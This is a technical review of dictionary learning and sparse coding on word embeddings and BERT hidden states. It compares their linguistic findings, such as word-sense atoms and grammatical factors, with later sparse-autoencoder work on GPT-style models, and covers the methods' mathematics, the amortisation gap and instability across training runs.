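# Dictionary learning on word embeddings and BERT, and what sparse autoencoders later made of its linguistic claims

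## Word vectors, hidden states and sparse dictionaries

Dictionary learning methods learn a set of directions from a collection of vectors and rewrite each vector as a sum of a few of those directions. Between about 2012 and 2022, researchers in natural language processing applied them to word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words in a computer, and then to the internal vectors of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They reported that many of the learned directions matched things linguists already had names for, such as one sense of an ambiguous word or a grammatical class. Since 2023, researchers have used a related tool, the sparse autoencoder, to extract much larger sets of directions from GPT-type models, which gives a way to check the older reports.

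### Static word vectors

A static word vector is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, that represents one word form in every sentence where it occurs. The numbers come from co-occurrence, meaning which words appear near each other. In 1957 the linguist J. R. Firth proposed that the words around a word reveal its sense. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways of turning this idea into vectors. The classical way starts from a large table with a row for each word and a column for each possible neighbour. Each cell counts how often the two appear close together, and simple linear algebra compresses each row into a short list. Newer methods, the best known being word2vec and GloVe, start with random numbers and gradually adjust them until the dot product of a word's vector with a neighbour's vector (multiply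 matching entries, add up the results) tracks how readily the two words occur together. "Nurse" and "doctor" both occur near "hospital" and "patient", so training moves their vectors in similar directions, although nobody has labelled either word as medical.

Differences between vectors carry information too. Subtracting "queen" from "king" gives roughly the same result as subtracting "woman" from "man". Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Word Embedding Visualization Via Dictionary Learning*, took such regularities as a reason to look for elementary components that many words share.

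A static vector's weakness is that it combines all uses of a word form. "Tie" has one vector, whether it means a garment, a drawn match or the act of fastening. The vectors that Zhang and colleagues studied came from lowercase text, so even the country and the porcelain share the entry "china".

### Hidden states in BERT and in GPT-style models

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind both BERT and GPT, splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token starts with a vector that depends only on its form and position, and every layer adds something computed from the other tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examines a BERT model with 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, so a passage of ten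 tokens yields 120 hidden states. Yun and colleagues call these vectors "contextualized word embeddings". The word "left" has one static vector, but its hidden states in "he left the country" and "his left hand" differ because the neighbouring words differ.

BERT was trained to predict some hidden words in each passage from the text on both sides. A GPT-style model is trained to predict the next token, and its computation at each position can use only the token there and the ones to its left.

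This difference affects any comparison of what the two kinds of model contain. Take the sentences "The bank raised its interest rates" and "The bank was steep and muddy". In BERT, the hidden state at "bank" can reflect "interest rates" or "muddy". In a GPT-style model, the hidden states at "bank" are the same for both sentences in every layer, because the sentences are identical up to that point. The model can distinguish the two senses only at later tokens. A direction that marks the financial sense of "bank" in BERT might therefore have no counterpart at the same word in a GPT-style model, even if that model tells the senses apart equally well.

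### From coordinates to directions

Single coordinates of a vector rarely measure a recognizable property, such as how animate a thing is or how formal a word is. Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, ranked words by their value on single coordinates of one set of static vectors. "Combat", "guard", "honor", "bow" and "trim" ranked highest on one coordinate, and "see", "n't", "recommended" and "depending" on another. Yun and colleagues found the single dimensions of BERT's hidden states no easier to interpret.

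Training static word vectors constrains the dot products between them, and rotating all the vectors together leaves every dot product the same. The rotated set fits the text exactly as well as the original, even though its coordinates have changed, so training doesn't give any axis a particular meaning. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, likewise see little reason to expect meaningful directions to line up with the coordinates of a transformer's hidden states.

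A transformer also contains neurons, units whose individual outputs pass through a nonlinear function, so the axes do have a special role there. Single neurons are still often uninterpretable. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper suggests superposition as the explanation. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons.

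The arithmetic behind that hypothesis applies to vectors in general. A space of 300 dimensions can hold at most 300 directions at right angles to each other, but a language has far more than 300 things worth distinguishing. Many more directions fit if they may overlap a little. Overlapping directions interfere with one another, but the interference is tolerable if few of them are in use at once. This condition plausibly holds for words, since most words have nothing to do with any given subject, such as fruit or telephones.

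### "Apple" as a sparse sum

Zhang and colleagues decomposed static vectors on this assumption, and Yun and colleagues later printed one result as an equation. It sets the vector for "apple" equal to a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | Weight |
|---|---|
| Mobile&IT | 0.22 |
| Fruit | 0.16 |
| Organism | 0.11 |
| Dessert | 0.09 |
| Other | 0.42 |

Each term except the last is a learned direction. The method learns these directions from the vectors alone. Zhang and colleagues labelled them afterwards by listing the words with large coefficients on each direction and looking for what those words have in common. "Pears", "oranges" and "grapes" are high on the list for "fruit", and "ipad", "iphone" and "itunes" are at the top of the list for "mobile&IT".

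"Other" pools the minor directions of each word, because Zhang and colleagues had space to display only the major ones. For "apple", it is larger than any named part, so the example leaves more than two fifths of the sum without an interpretation. The weights add up to 1 and are best read as shares of a total. Each direction in that study had a length of 1, so weights adding up to 1 could not produce a vector longer than 1, but the word vectors had an average length of about 7.2.

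In general form, the assumption is that a vector $x$ satisfies

$$x = \Phi\alpha + \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small error. The matrix $\Phi$ is the dictionary. Each of its columns is one direction, or atom. The list $\alpha$ is the sparse code of $x$: it has one coefficient for every atom in the dictionary, and most of the coefficients are zero. Zhang and colleagues and Yun and colleagues also required the coefficients to be zero or positive, so that an atom can contribute to a vector or stay out of it but never count against it. All vectors in the collection share the same dictionary, while each has its own code.

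A dictionary is overcomplete when it has more atoms than the vectors have coordinates. Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 atoms for vectors with 300 coordinates, and Faruqui and colleagues used 3,000 for GloVe vectors of the same length. In Faruqui's sparse codes, 91 percent of the coefficients are zero, but an average word still has about 270 active atoms, many more than the four named in the apple equation.

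When a dictionary is overcomplete, meaning it has more atoms than the vectors have dimensions, a vector generally has infinitely many exact decompositions, just as a point on a map can be reached by many mixtures of steps north, east and north-east. Sparsity narrows the choice by favouring decompositions that use few atoms. The researcher chooses how strictly to enforce sparsity, and a different setting can yield different atoms from the same vectors.

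The literature has several names for what $\Phi$ contains:

| Study | Vectors decomposed | Name for one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues | Static word vectors | Basis vector |
| Arora and colleagues | Static word vectors | Atom of discourse, or discourse atom |
| Zhang and colleagues | Static word vectors | Word factor |
| Yun and colleagues | Hidden states of BERT | Transformer factor |
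| Cunningham and colleagues | Mainly hidden states of Pythia, a family of GPT-style models | Dictionary feature |
| Bricken and colleagues | Neuron activations in a one-layer GPT-style model | Feature |

These names mean nearly the same thing. Sparse autoencoder researchers also use "latent" for one unit of the autoencoder, together with its atom and its activation. "Feature" is the loosest term. Bricken and colleagues use it for a direction. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use it for the activation value, interchangeably with "activation", "neuron" and "dimension", and keep "concept" for the property of the text that a person would name. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the features they learned from the unknown "ground truth" features they suppose the network has. An atom is part of a fitted decomposition, and showing that the model uses it takes further evidence.

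### From image patches to language models

The method came to language from the study of vision. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, fitted sparse codes to small patches of nature photographs and obtained localised, oriented patterns, much like those to which cells in the primary visual cortex respond. Their 1997 paper, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, gave particular attention to the overcomplete case. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, brought sparsity and non-negative coefficients to models of word meaning. In 2015 Faruqui and colleagues showed how to convert any existing word vectors into longer, sparse ones. Arora and colleagues, in a 2016 preprint published in a journal in 2018, explained mathematically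 why the senses of a word should add up inside its vector, and described the senses with about 2,000 discourse atoms. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues, including Olshausen, used the decomposition to visualise word vectors and proposed trying it on transformers. Yun and colleagues, again including Olshausen, applied it to BERT in 2021. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge then described early results with sparse autoencoders in an interim report. Cunningham and colleagues built on that report in September 2023 and called their approach similar to that of Yun and colleagues. Bricken and colleagues followed in October, remarking that the decomposition itself was ordinary dictionary learning.

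Opinion on sparse autoencoders has since become more divided. Peng and colleagues review evaluations in which simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders at detecting concepts named in advance, and argue that the autoencoders' strength is finding concepts nobody had thought to list. Nouns, verbs and dictionary senses are all named in advance, so failing to find a clean latent for one of them is weak evidence that the model lacks the distinction.

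### The linguistic claims

A part of speech is the grammatical class of a word in its sentence. For example, "left" is a verb in "he left the country" and an adjective in "his left hand". To test whether an atom tracks such a class, researchers need text that people have labeled. The Brown corpus, which Yun and colleagues used, labels every word with its part of speech. A treebank also records how the words of each sentence fit together. In the Penn Treebank, for example, annotators marked which words form a noun phrase and which form a clause. A syntactic dependency is a grammatical link between two words. In "The dogs in the yard bark", "dogs" is the subject of "bark", although three words separate them. Polysemy means that one word form has several meanings, as "tie" does.

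The older studies claim that the static vector of a polysemous word is a sum of atoms for its several meanings, and that a single atom in BERT can respond to one meaning of a word and ignore the others. They also claim that atoms correspond to parts of speech and inflection. Zhang and colleagues reported atoms for superlatives and for the past tense, and Yun and colleagues reported one for "left" as a verb, which is also their main example of a word sense. The older studies also report atoms in BERT that respond to phrase patterns, such as a run of adjectives or a measurement followed by its conversion in parentheses.

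The last claim is that some atoms capture long-range dependencies. Yun and colleagues use this term for patterns spread over a long stretch of text, which need not involve a grammatical link between two words. One of their example atoms responds to text that repeats itself, and another responds to the opening of a biography.

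## How the dictionaries are fitted: sparse coding and sparse autoencoders

Writing vectors as $x = \Phi\alpha + \epsilon$ requires learning both the dictionary $\Phi$ and the sparse codes $\alpha$ from the vectors alone. Solving for both together is hard because the answer depends on where the search starts, so the sparse coding studies alternate between two easier problems. One step uses standard methods to find a code for each vector while the dictionary's atoms stay fixed. The next improves the atoms while the codes stay fixed, which is close to ordinary least squares. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search for codes with a small trained network.

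### K-SVD and five atoms per word

Arora and colleagues fixed two numbers in advance, the size of the dictionary $m$ and the largest number of atoms $k$ that any word may use. Within those limits they minimised the total squared error

$$\sum_{w}\Big\| v_w-\sum_{j=1}^{m}\alpha_{w,j}A_j\Big\|_2^2$$

where $v_w$ is the vector of word $w$ and the $A_j$ are atoms of length 1. The vectors had 300 dimensions and came from a Wikipedia corpus of 3 billion tokens.

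The algorithm they used, K-SVD, repeats two steps. The first finds a code for every word, usually by a greedy search that picks the atom that best matches the word's vector, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what is left until it has $k$ atoms. The second step updates the atoms one at a time. For an atom about clothing, the algorithm gathers the words whose codes currently include it, subtracts the contributions of their other atoms, and finds the single direction that best fits the remainders. A singular value decomposition, a standard way of factoring a matrix, gives both that direction and the new coefficients.

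Arora and colleagues describe the procedure as clustering with overlaps, where the atoms act as cluster centres and each word can belong to up to $k$ clusters. Because there are far fewer atoms than words, the garment sense of "tie" has to share an atom with "trousers" and "blouse".

They settled on $k=5$ after trying several alternatives, including a limit that grew with a word's frequency, which worked no better. They reason that the atoms in one word's code tend to point in quite different directions, so the squared coefficients sum to at most roughly the squared length of the word's vector. A longer code divides that total among more atoms, and some coefficients become too small to tell from noise. Raising $k$ did bring in atoms for further senses, but also many that matched no sense. Even at $k=5$, the last atom or two in a word's code is often a mistake.

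Arora and colleagues chose $m$ by running the algorithm several times from different random starts. With about 2,000 atoms, a large fraction of the atoms from one run had a very close counterpart in another. Combining two dictionaries and merging the duplicates gave a dictionary about the same size as either, whereas two unrelated dictionaries would have given one twice as large.

Arora and colleagues then discarded around 100 atoms that either contributed to a great many words or had no words close to them. They suspect that these atoms, which looked meaningless, come from grammar and very common words, which affect co-occurrence in ways that a model of topics cannot explain. The filter may therefore have removed some grammatical information, so finding little grammar in the 2,000 discourse atoms would be weak evidence that static vectors lack it.

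K-SVD allowed negative coefficients, but most came out positive. Arora and colleagues guess that this is because the topics under discussion explain a word's appearance better than the topics that are absent.

### A penalty in place of a limit

Faruqui and colleagues had taken a different route a year earlier. They set no limit on the number of atoms and charged for their use instead, minimising

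$$\sum_i \|x_i-\Phi\alpha_i\|_2^2+\lambda\|\alpha_i\|_1+\tau\|\Phi\|_2^2$$

The term $\|\alpha_i\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and $\lambda$ sets its weight in the objective. An atom enters a code only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. This produces exact zeros because the penalty per unit is the same for tiny coefficients as for large ones. A penalty on squared coefficients would be almost zero for tiny values and would leave many of them in place.

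The last term limits the length of the atoms. Without it, doubling an atom's length and halving its coefficient would halve the penalty on that coefficient without changing the sum. Later studies prevent this by restricting atoms to a length of 1 or less.

With a penalty, the number of active atoms varies from word to word and depends on $\lambda$. Words in Faruqui and colleagues' study had about 270 active atoms on average, compared with at most five in Arora and colleagues' study. A person can read and name five atoms, but can hardly do that with 270. Both studies use the same basic equation and call their codes sparse, but only Arora and colleagues' codes give a short list of senses.

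### Sparse coding on BERT's hidden states

Yun and colleagues also used a penalty, together with their rule against negative coefficients. For each hidden state $x$, with the current dictionary held fixed, they solved

$$\min_{\alpha\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\|x-\Phi\alpha\|_2^2+0.27\sum_j\alpha_j$$

and then held the codes fixed and adjusted the atoms to reduce the squared error. They drew hidden states from several layers into one dictionary.

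Yun and colleagues solved for the codes with FISTA, the fast iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm. Each iteration computes the remaining error, raises or lowers every coefficient according to how well its atom matches that error, subtracts a fixed amount for the penalty, and sets anything below zero to zero. It also carries over some momentum from the previous iteration, which is why the algorithm is called "fast". The codes usually settled within 300 iterations, but Yun and colleagues ran 1,000 to avoid numerical trouble.

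A small example with three atoms in the plane, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, shows the penalty's effect. The vector $(1.2,1.6)$ is twice the third atom, so the codes $(1.2,\,1.6,\,0)$ and $(0,0,2)$ both rebuild it perfectly. The first has coefficients adding up to 2.8 and a loss of 0.756, while the second has a loss of 0.54. The code with the lowest loss is $(0,\,0,\,1.73)$, at about 0.504. Its coefficient is below the true value of 2 by exactly the penalty weight, 0.27, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small reconstruction error.

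The solver reaches this solution over many iterations. Starting from zero, with a step size of one half and no momentum, its first iteration gives $(0.465,\,0.665,\,0.865)$, with all three atoms active. The third atom then gradually replaces the other two, whose coefficients reach zero after a little more than 30 iterations. Iterative methods are useful mainly for this competition, in which an atom's coefficient depends on which other atoms are available to explain the same vector.

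Yun and colleagues fitted the dictionary in batches of 200 hidden states. For each batch, they found the codes and then updated the atoms once. They repeated this for 200,000 batches, or 40 million draws from the data, which took about two days on a single Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics card. They tried penalties from 0.03 to 3 and chose 0.27, but reported no score to support that choice.

The paper does not give the number of atoms, $m$, and says only that it is typically larger than the dimension of the vectors, here 768. The public viewer has only 532 factors, numbered 0 to 531, so either it shows part of a larger dictionary or the dictionary was not overcomplete. We therefore can't tell from these numbers how finely the dictionary could divide the language, which matters when comparing it with an autoencoder that has tens of thousands of latents.

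Yun and colleagues released their code, and the blogger credwood later adapted it for GPT-style models. Credwood writes in *Sparse Dictionary Learning and Transformer Interpretability* that in practice the code takes hidden states from every other layer. The "sentences" it uses are stretches of text cut to a set length, which often start or stop in the middle of a sentence. The cuts probably make little difference for an atom that responds to a single word, but they could matter more for patterns that depend on where a clause or a biography begins.

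### The pull of frequent words

Each word counts once in Arora and colleagues' fit, but once per occurrence in a fit to hidden states. If a corpus contains "the" 60,000 times and "telephone" 60 times, "the" has a thousand times as much influence on the dictionary in a plain fit to the corpus's hidden states. A slight improvement in rebuilding "the" can then outweigh a large one for "telephone".

To prevent this, Yun and colleagues weighted the data by inverse frequency when they updated the atoms. The stated aim was for every word in the vocabulary to contribute equally. Their printed formula puts the weights between the dictionary and the codes, where the dimensions of the matrices do not match. credwood describes the code as weighting each token's error instead, and that version does what the paper intends:

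$$\min_{\Phi}\ \tfrac12\sum_i \frac{1}{f(x_i)}\,\|x_i-\Phi\alpha_i\|_2^2,\qquad \|\Phi_{:,j}\|_2\le 1$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the frequency of the token behind the hidden state $x_i$. In the example, the 60,000 occurrences of "the" now carry the same total weight, 1, as the 60 occurrences of "telephone". The weighting affects only the atoms. Once the dictionary is finished, the solver codes a hidden state for "the" like any other.

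Much of English grammar is carried by a few very frequent words, such as determiners, prepositions and pronouns. When every word form has equal weight, all the determiners together make up a tiny share of the total, so an atom that separates two uses of "the" improves the fit very little. By contrast, an atom for the past tense helps to rebuild the forms of thousands of verbs, most of them uncommon, so it stays as useful under this weighting or becomes more so. One would therefore expect Yun and colleagues' dictionary to favour grammar that spreads over many words and to neglect distinctions within a few function words.

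The examples from Yun and colleagues only partly fit this expectation. Factor 99, which they label "past tense", is the kind of atom that should do well. But factor 51 responds to the possessive "'s", a very common token, and factor 25 to relative clauses with "which" and "who", so the dictionary can evidently learn atoms tied to frequent words despite the weighting. They report no dictionary fitted without the weighting, so the size of its effect is unknown. If an atom for determiners were missing, for example, the cause might be the weights rather than BERT.

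The usual loss for a sparse autoencoder does not adjust for word frequency, so "the" keeps its full influence and the dictionary is more likely to include atoms for function words and punctuation. If a researcher finds more such atoms in a GPT-style model than Yun and colleagues found in BERT, the difference could come from the model or from the weighting in the loss.

### From a solver to an encoder

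Autoencoders, like sparse coding, were first used in this field on static word vectors. In *SPINE*, Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2018) trained a network to reconstruct GloVe and word2vec vectors from 1,000 hidden units, each with an activation between 0 and 1. To the reconstruction error, the loss added one term that held down each unit's average activation and another, built from $z(1-z)$ for an activation $z$, that pushed individual activations towards 0 or 1. Like Faruqui and colleagues with sparse coding, they wanted word vectors whose coordinates people could interpret.

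The sparse autoencoders that researchers now train on language models are simpler. As Peng and colleagues set it out, the standard network takes a vector $x$ and computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The activations $z$ are the sparse code, and the columns of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the atoms. The loss is the familiar one, squared error plus $\lambda\|z\|_1$. What has changed is how the code comes about. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together by gradient descent, and afterwards each new vector needs one matrix multiplication and no search.

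A common variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest activations. This restores the fixed limit that Arora and colleagues used, but the encoder has to choose which activations to keep in a single pass. Peng and colleagues trace the penalised version to Coates and Ng in 2011 and TopK to Makhzani and Frey in 2014. Both versions predate their use on language models, and early work of this kind trained on images.

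Cunningham and colleagues used one matrix as the decoder and its transpose as the encoder. They trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors, comparable to Yun and colleagues' 40 million draws. Bricken and colleagues let the two matrices differ and used 8 billion activation vectors to train dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on a layer of 512 neurons. At the speed Yun and colleagues report, processing 8 billion vectors would have taken about 400 days on their graphics card.

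Bricken and colleagues gave two reasons for preferring an autoencoder to the older iterative methods. It scales better, and they worried that the iterative methods are too powerful. An iterative solver might recover a direction through a long calculation that the language model cannot perform. That direction would describe the vectors correctly, but the model could not use it. An autoencoder's encoder resembles a layer of the model, so what it can extract is closer to what the model can extract. This argument has some force for a one-layer model but less for a deep one, because a transformer with dozens of layers can spread a calculation over many of them.

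Cunningham and colleagues noted that Yun and colleagues had fitted a dictionary to all layers at once, and Bricken and colleagues described their own method as a deliberately weak form of dictionary learning. Before the larger autoencoder results appeared, when Anthropic had published results only on toy models, credwood called Yun and colleagues' study the most promising work in the area.

Adly Templeton contributed to both literatures, publishing *Word Equations*, a study of sparse coding on static word vectors, in 2021 before becoming second author of Bricken and colleagues' paper. Templeton built the dictionary largely from the vectors of words, so each word is coded as a short sum of others and every atom comes with a label. This avoids having to guess names for the atoms afterwards, but the method can find only directions for which a word or a chosen grammatical concept already exists.

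In sparse coding, an atom's direction both helps determine its coefficient and forms its contribution to the rebuilt vector. A sparse autoencoder splits these roles between two matrices. The encoder weights determine when a latent is active, and the decoder column determines what it adds. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) compares both with the model's own token vectors. The two directions line up closely in autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models but diverge in those for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama's early layers, a latent's encoder weights often match a coherent group of input tokens, but its decoder column hardly ever matches a coherent group of output tokens. The pattern reverses in late layers. An early latent in Llama may therefore have a clear meaning as a detector of certain words but none as a prediction of the next word.

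### The amortisation gap

An encoder pays for its speed in accuracy. The small example gives the simplest case. Use the three atoms as encoder weights, with no bias, and the activations for $(1.2,1.6)$ are just the dot products with each atom:

| How the code is found | Code | Rebuilt vector |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search, at most one atom | (0, 0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Penalty of 0.27, solved to the end | (0, 0, 1.73) | (1.04, 1.38) |
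| One pass through the encoder | (1.2, 1.6, 2.0) | (2.4, 3.2) |
| One pass, keeping the largest activation | (0, 0, 2) | (1.2, 1.6) |

The plain encoder activates all three atoms and reconstructs a vector twice as long as it should be. It computes each activation from the input alone, so the first two atoms stay active even though the third is enough to reconstruct the input. TopK fixes this case, but only because whoever set k knew in advance that one atom was enough.

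Training would find better weights than these, but it cannot remove the problem entirely. The third atom is a positive mixture of the other two, $0.6$ of the first plus $0.8$ of the second. Encoder weights whose dot products with both of those are zero or less therefore also have a dot product of zero or less with the third. Without a bias, no latent can be active for the third atom and inactive for the first two. A bias helps for vectors of a particular length. For example, weights of $(2.5,2.5)$ and a bias of $-5$ give 2 for $(1.2,1.6)$ and 0 for both $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. But for $(4,0)$, a longer copy of the first atom, the same latent has an activation of 5 when it should be 0.

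Linguistic atoms could easily overlap in this way. For example, one atom might represent the word "left" in general, another verbs, and a third, lying somewhere between them, "left" as a verb. A solver can represent a hidden state with the third atom alone, whereas an encoder is likely to activate all three. The top-activating examples for the general atoms would then include cases that the specific atom already covers.

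The amortisation gap is the difference in quality between the encoder's codes and the best available codes. It is called "amortised" because the computation spent on training is spread over all later vectors. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that an encoder of the standard form cannot always recover the correct sparse code, even when other methods can. They also separated encoding from decoding and compared the standard encoder with stronger methods, which recovered the true codes substantially better with a small amount of extra computation. On activations from language models, more expressive encoders also gave latents that were easier to interpret.

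That last result is evidence against the worry that a stronger method will mostly find directions that people can't use, but it doesn't settle whether the model uses them. The gap also complicates the comparison between BERT and GPT-style models. When a latent blurs a distinction, there are at least two possible causes. The model itself may blur it, or the encoder may have failed to separate atoms that a solver would have kept apart.

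### Different runs, different atoms

If a dictionary reflects something in the vectors, two runs from different random starts should find mostly the same atoms. Arora and colleagues saw substantial overlap between runs and used it to choose their dictionary size. But they give no percentage, and no cutoff for how close two atoms must be to count as the same.

Sparse autoencoders seem less stable across training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When autoencoders with about 131,000 latents were trained on part of Llama 3 8B, only around 30 percent of the latents were shared across runs. They saw the same instability in several layers of three language models. Autoencoders with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK autoencoders,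 even at the same level of sparsity.

The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Arora and colleagues had fewer than 7 atoms for each dimension of their vectors, while Paulo and Belrose had 32. A large dictionary can divide the same words among its atoms in many ways. One run might produce a single atom for fruit and another might produce separate atoms for citrus and berries. These would be counted as mismatches even though both dictionaries cover the same words.

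Dictionary size also complicates the measurement. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers*, an early follow-up to the interim report by Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, studied a six-layer transformer. It compared dictionaries by mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), which finds the closest match in one dictionary for each atom in another and averages the similarities. The score rose quickly as the dictionaries grew, then levelled off. Some of that rise could be due to chance, because a larger dictionary has more atoms that might match closely.

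Instability between runs weakens negative findings about language more than positive ones. If an atom responds reliably to the past tense, that is a fact about the vectors, even if the next run decomposes them differently. But if one run yields no such atom, another still might. Counts are also fragile, since one dictionary may have twelve atoms for a grammatical class and the next a different number. Yun and colleagues describe the factors of a single dictionary and report no comparison between runs, so it is unknown how many of their examples would reappear in another run.

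## Word senses inside a single word vector

A static vector has to cover every use of a word form at once, and many researchers assumed that this blurs the senses beyond recovery. Arora and colleagues argued that the senses survive as separate terms in a sum:

$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{tie}_1}+\alpha_2 v_{\text{tie}_2}+\alpha_3 v_{\text{tie}_3}+\cdots$$

The vectors on the right come from a thought experiment. Suppose someone relabelled every "tie" in the corpus as "tie₁" where it means the garment, "tie₂" where it means a drawn match and "tie₃" where it means fastening. Training would then produce a separate vector for each sense. The claim is that the ordinary vector for "tie", trained on the unlabelled corpus, is close to a weighted sum of these sense vectors, with no negative weights.

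### Why the senses should add up

The argument rests on a model of how text comes about. At each point in the corpus there is a discourse, a vector $c$ that stands for the subject under discussion. In the Gaussian random-walk model, $c$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. Given $c$, the $n$ words in a short window of text appear independently of one another, each with probability

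$$\Pr[w\mid c]=\frac{\exp(c\cdot v_w)}{Z_c}$$

where $Z_c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A discourse about clothing points in roughly the same direction as the vectors for "shirt" and "trousers", so those words become likely. In an earlier form of the model, fitted to Wikipedia, a typical discourse concentrated its probability on around 100 words.

Theorem 1 states that a word's vector is a linear map of its average context. If $s$ is a random window, then

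$$v_w \approx A\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac1n\sum_{w_i\in s}v_{w_i}\;\Big|\;w\in s\Big]$$

with the same matrix $A$ for every word. The proof compares two estimates of the discourse. Someone who knows only that the window contains $w$ should expect the discourse to be $(\Sigma^{-1}+2I)^{-1}v_w$. Someone who knows all $n$ words should expect $(\Sigma^{-1}+2nI)^{-1}\sum_i v_{w_i}$. Both formulas follow from Bayes' rule and the assumption that $Z_c$ is close to a constant times $\exp(\|c\|^2)$. Averaging the better-informed estimate over all windows that contain $w$ must give the less-informed one. Setting the two equal and solving for $v_w$ gives the theorem, with $A=n(\Sigma^{-1}+2I)(\Sigma^{-1}+2nI)^{-1}$.

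Theorem 2 follows almost at once. If a word has two senses that occur $f_1$ and $f_2$ times, then in a long enough corpus

$$v_w\approx\frac{f_1}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{s_1}+\frac{f_2}{f_1+f_2}\,v_{s_2}$$

so the weights are the relative frequencies of the senses.

In an invented two-dimensional example, "tie" occurs 1,000 times, 600 times as a garment and 400 times as a drawn match. The garment windows average to $(2,0)$ and the match windows to $(0,1)$, and $A$ doubles the second coordinate. If the senses were labelled, Theorem 1 would give them the vectors $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. Without labels, the average over all 1,000 windows is $0.6\,(2,0)+0.4\,(0,1)=(1.2,\,0.4)$, and $A$ turns this into $(1.2,\,0.8)$, which equals $0.6\,(2,0)+0.4\,(0,2)$, the weighted average of the two sense vectors. This works because the average over a mixed group is the weighted average of the group averages, and a linear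 map preserves weighted averages.

The two senses in this example are at right angles, but the theorem does not require this. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) makes the same point with "bank", writing its vector as an average of its financial, river and seat senses, weighted by frequency.

### What happens to rare senses

Under Theorem 2, a sense that accounts for 5 percent of a word's occurrences gets a weight of 0.05. If the word has two senses whose vectors are equally long and at right angles, the cosine between the word's vector and the rare sense's vector is also about 0.05. *Geometry of Polysemy* (Mu, Bhat and Viswanath, 2016) reports an average cosine of 0.134 between random pairs of word2vec vectors, so such a sense would be very hard to detect. Its vector is probably shorter too, since *On the Curious Case of ℓ2 norm of Sense Embeddings* (2022) reports that the squared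 length of a sense vector is proportional to the logarithm of the sense's frequency.

An earlier version of Arora and colleagues' paper reported more optimistic results. They made 100 artificial words, each by merging two random words, and trained a vector for each while keeping all other vectors fixed. Each new vector lay almost in the plane of the two old ones, with an average cosine of 0.97. The more frequent word had a weight of about 1 whatever the frequencies, and the rarer one had a weight of roughly $1-0.5\log_{10} r$, where $r$ is the ratio of the frequencies. For a split of 95 to 5, the rare sense would have a weight of 0.36 and a cosine of about 0.34 with the new vector.

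Their explanation was that these embedding methods work with logarithms of co-occurrence counts. Merging makes the rare word's form 20 times as frequent, which divides the count ratio linking it to each of the rare word's neighbours by about 20. On a logarithmic scale this subtracts only about 3 from the association score, so a strong association can survive.

The published theorem uses relative frequencies and no logarithm, although a later passage of the paper still refers to a logarithm in it. Cosine tests can hardly distinguish between the two rules. For the 95 to 5 split, the vectors they predict have a cosine of 0.96 with each other, because the frequent sense dominates both. The difference matters mostly for rare senses, which are the ones a dictionary method would be most useful for finding.

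### Atoms shared between words

Even if the sum is correct, it does not identify the senses. In the invented case, $(1.2,0.8)$ equals both $0.6\,(2,0)+0.4\,(0,2)$ and $0.6\,(1,1)+0.4\,(1.5,0.5)$. Any vector can serve as the first sense, because some second vector will complete the sum, so a single word's vector places no restriction on its senses.

Other words restrict the choice of directions. Arora and colleagues coded about 60,000 words with about 2,000 atoms and at most five atoms per word, so an atom is used for up to 150 words on average. A clothing direction helps code both "tie" and "trousers", while a direction such as $(1,1)$ might complete the sum for "tie" but be useless for "trousers". The clothing atom then stands in for that sense of "tie" and represents the discourse in which the sense occurs. It has a large dot product with the hypothetical vector $v_{\text{tie}_1}$ but need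 not equal it.

The result for "tie" and "spring" was as follows, with each atom represented by some of the words closest to it:

| Word | Closest words to the atom | Likely subject |
|---|---|---|
| tie | trousers, blouse, waistcoat, skirt | clothing |
| tie | season, teams, winning, league | sports competitions |
| tie | scoreline, goalless, equaliser, replay | football scores |
| tie | wires, cables, wiring, electrical | wiring |
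| tie | operatic, soprano, mezzo, contralto | opera singers |
| spring | beginning, until, months, earlier | dates and periods |
| spring | dampers, brakes, suspension, absorbers | vehicle suspension |
| spring | flower, flowers, flowering, fragrant | flowers |
| spring | creek, brook, river, fork | streams |
| spring | humid, winters, summers, warm | climate |

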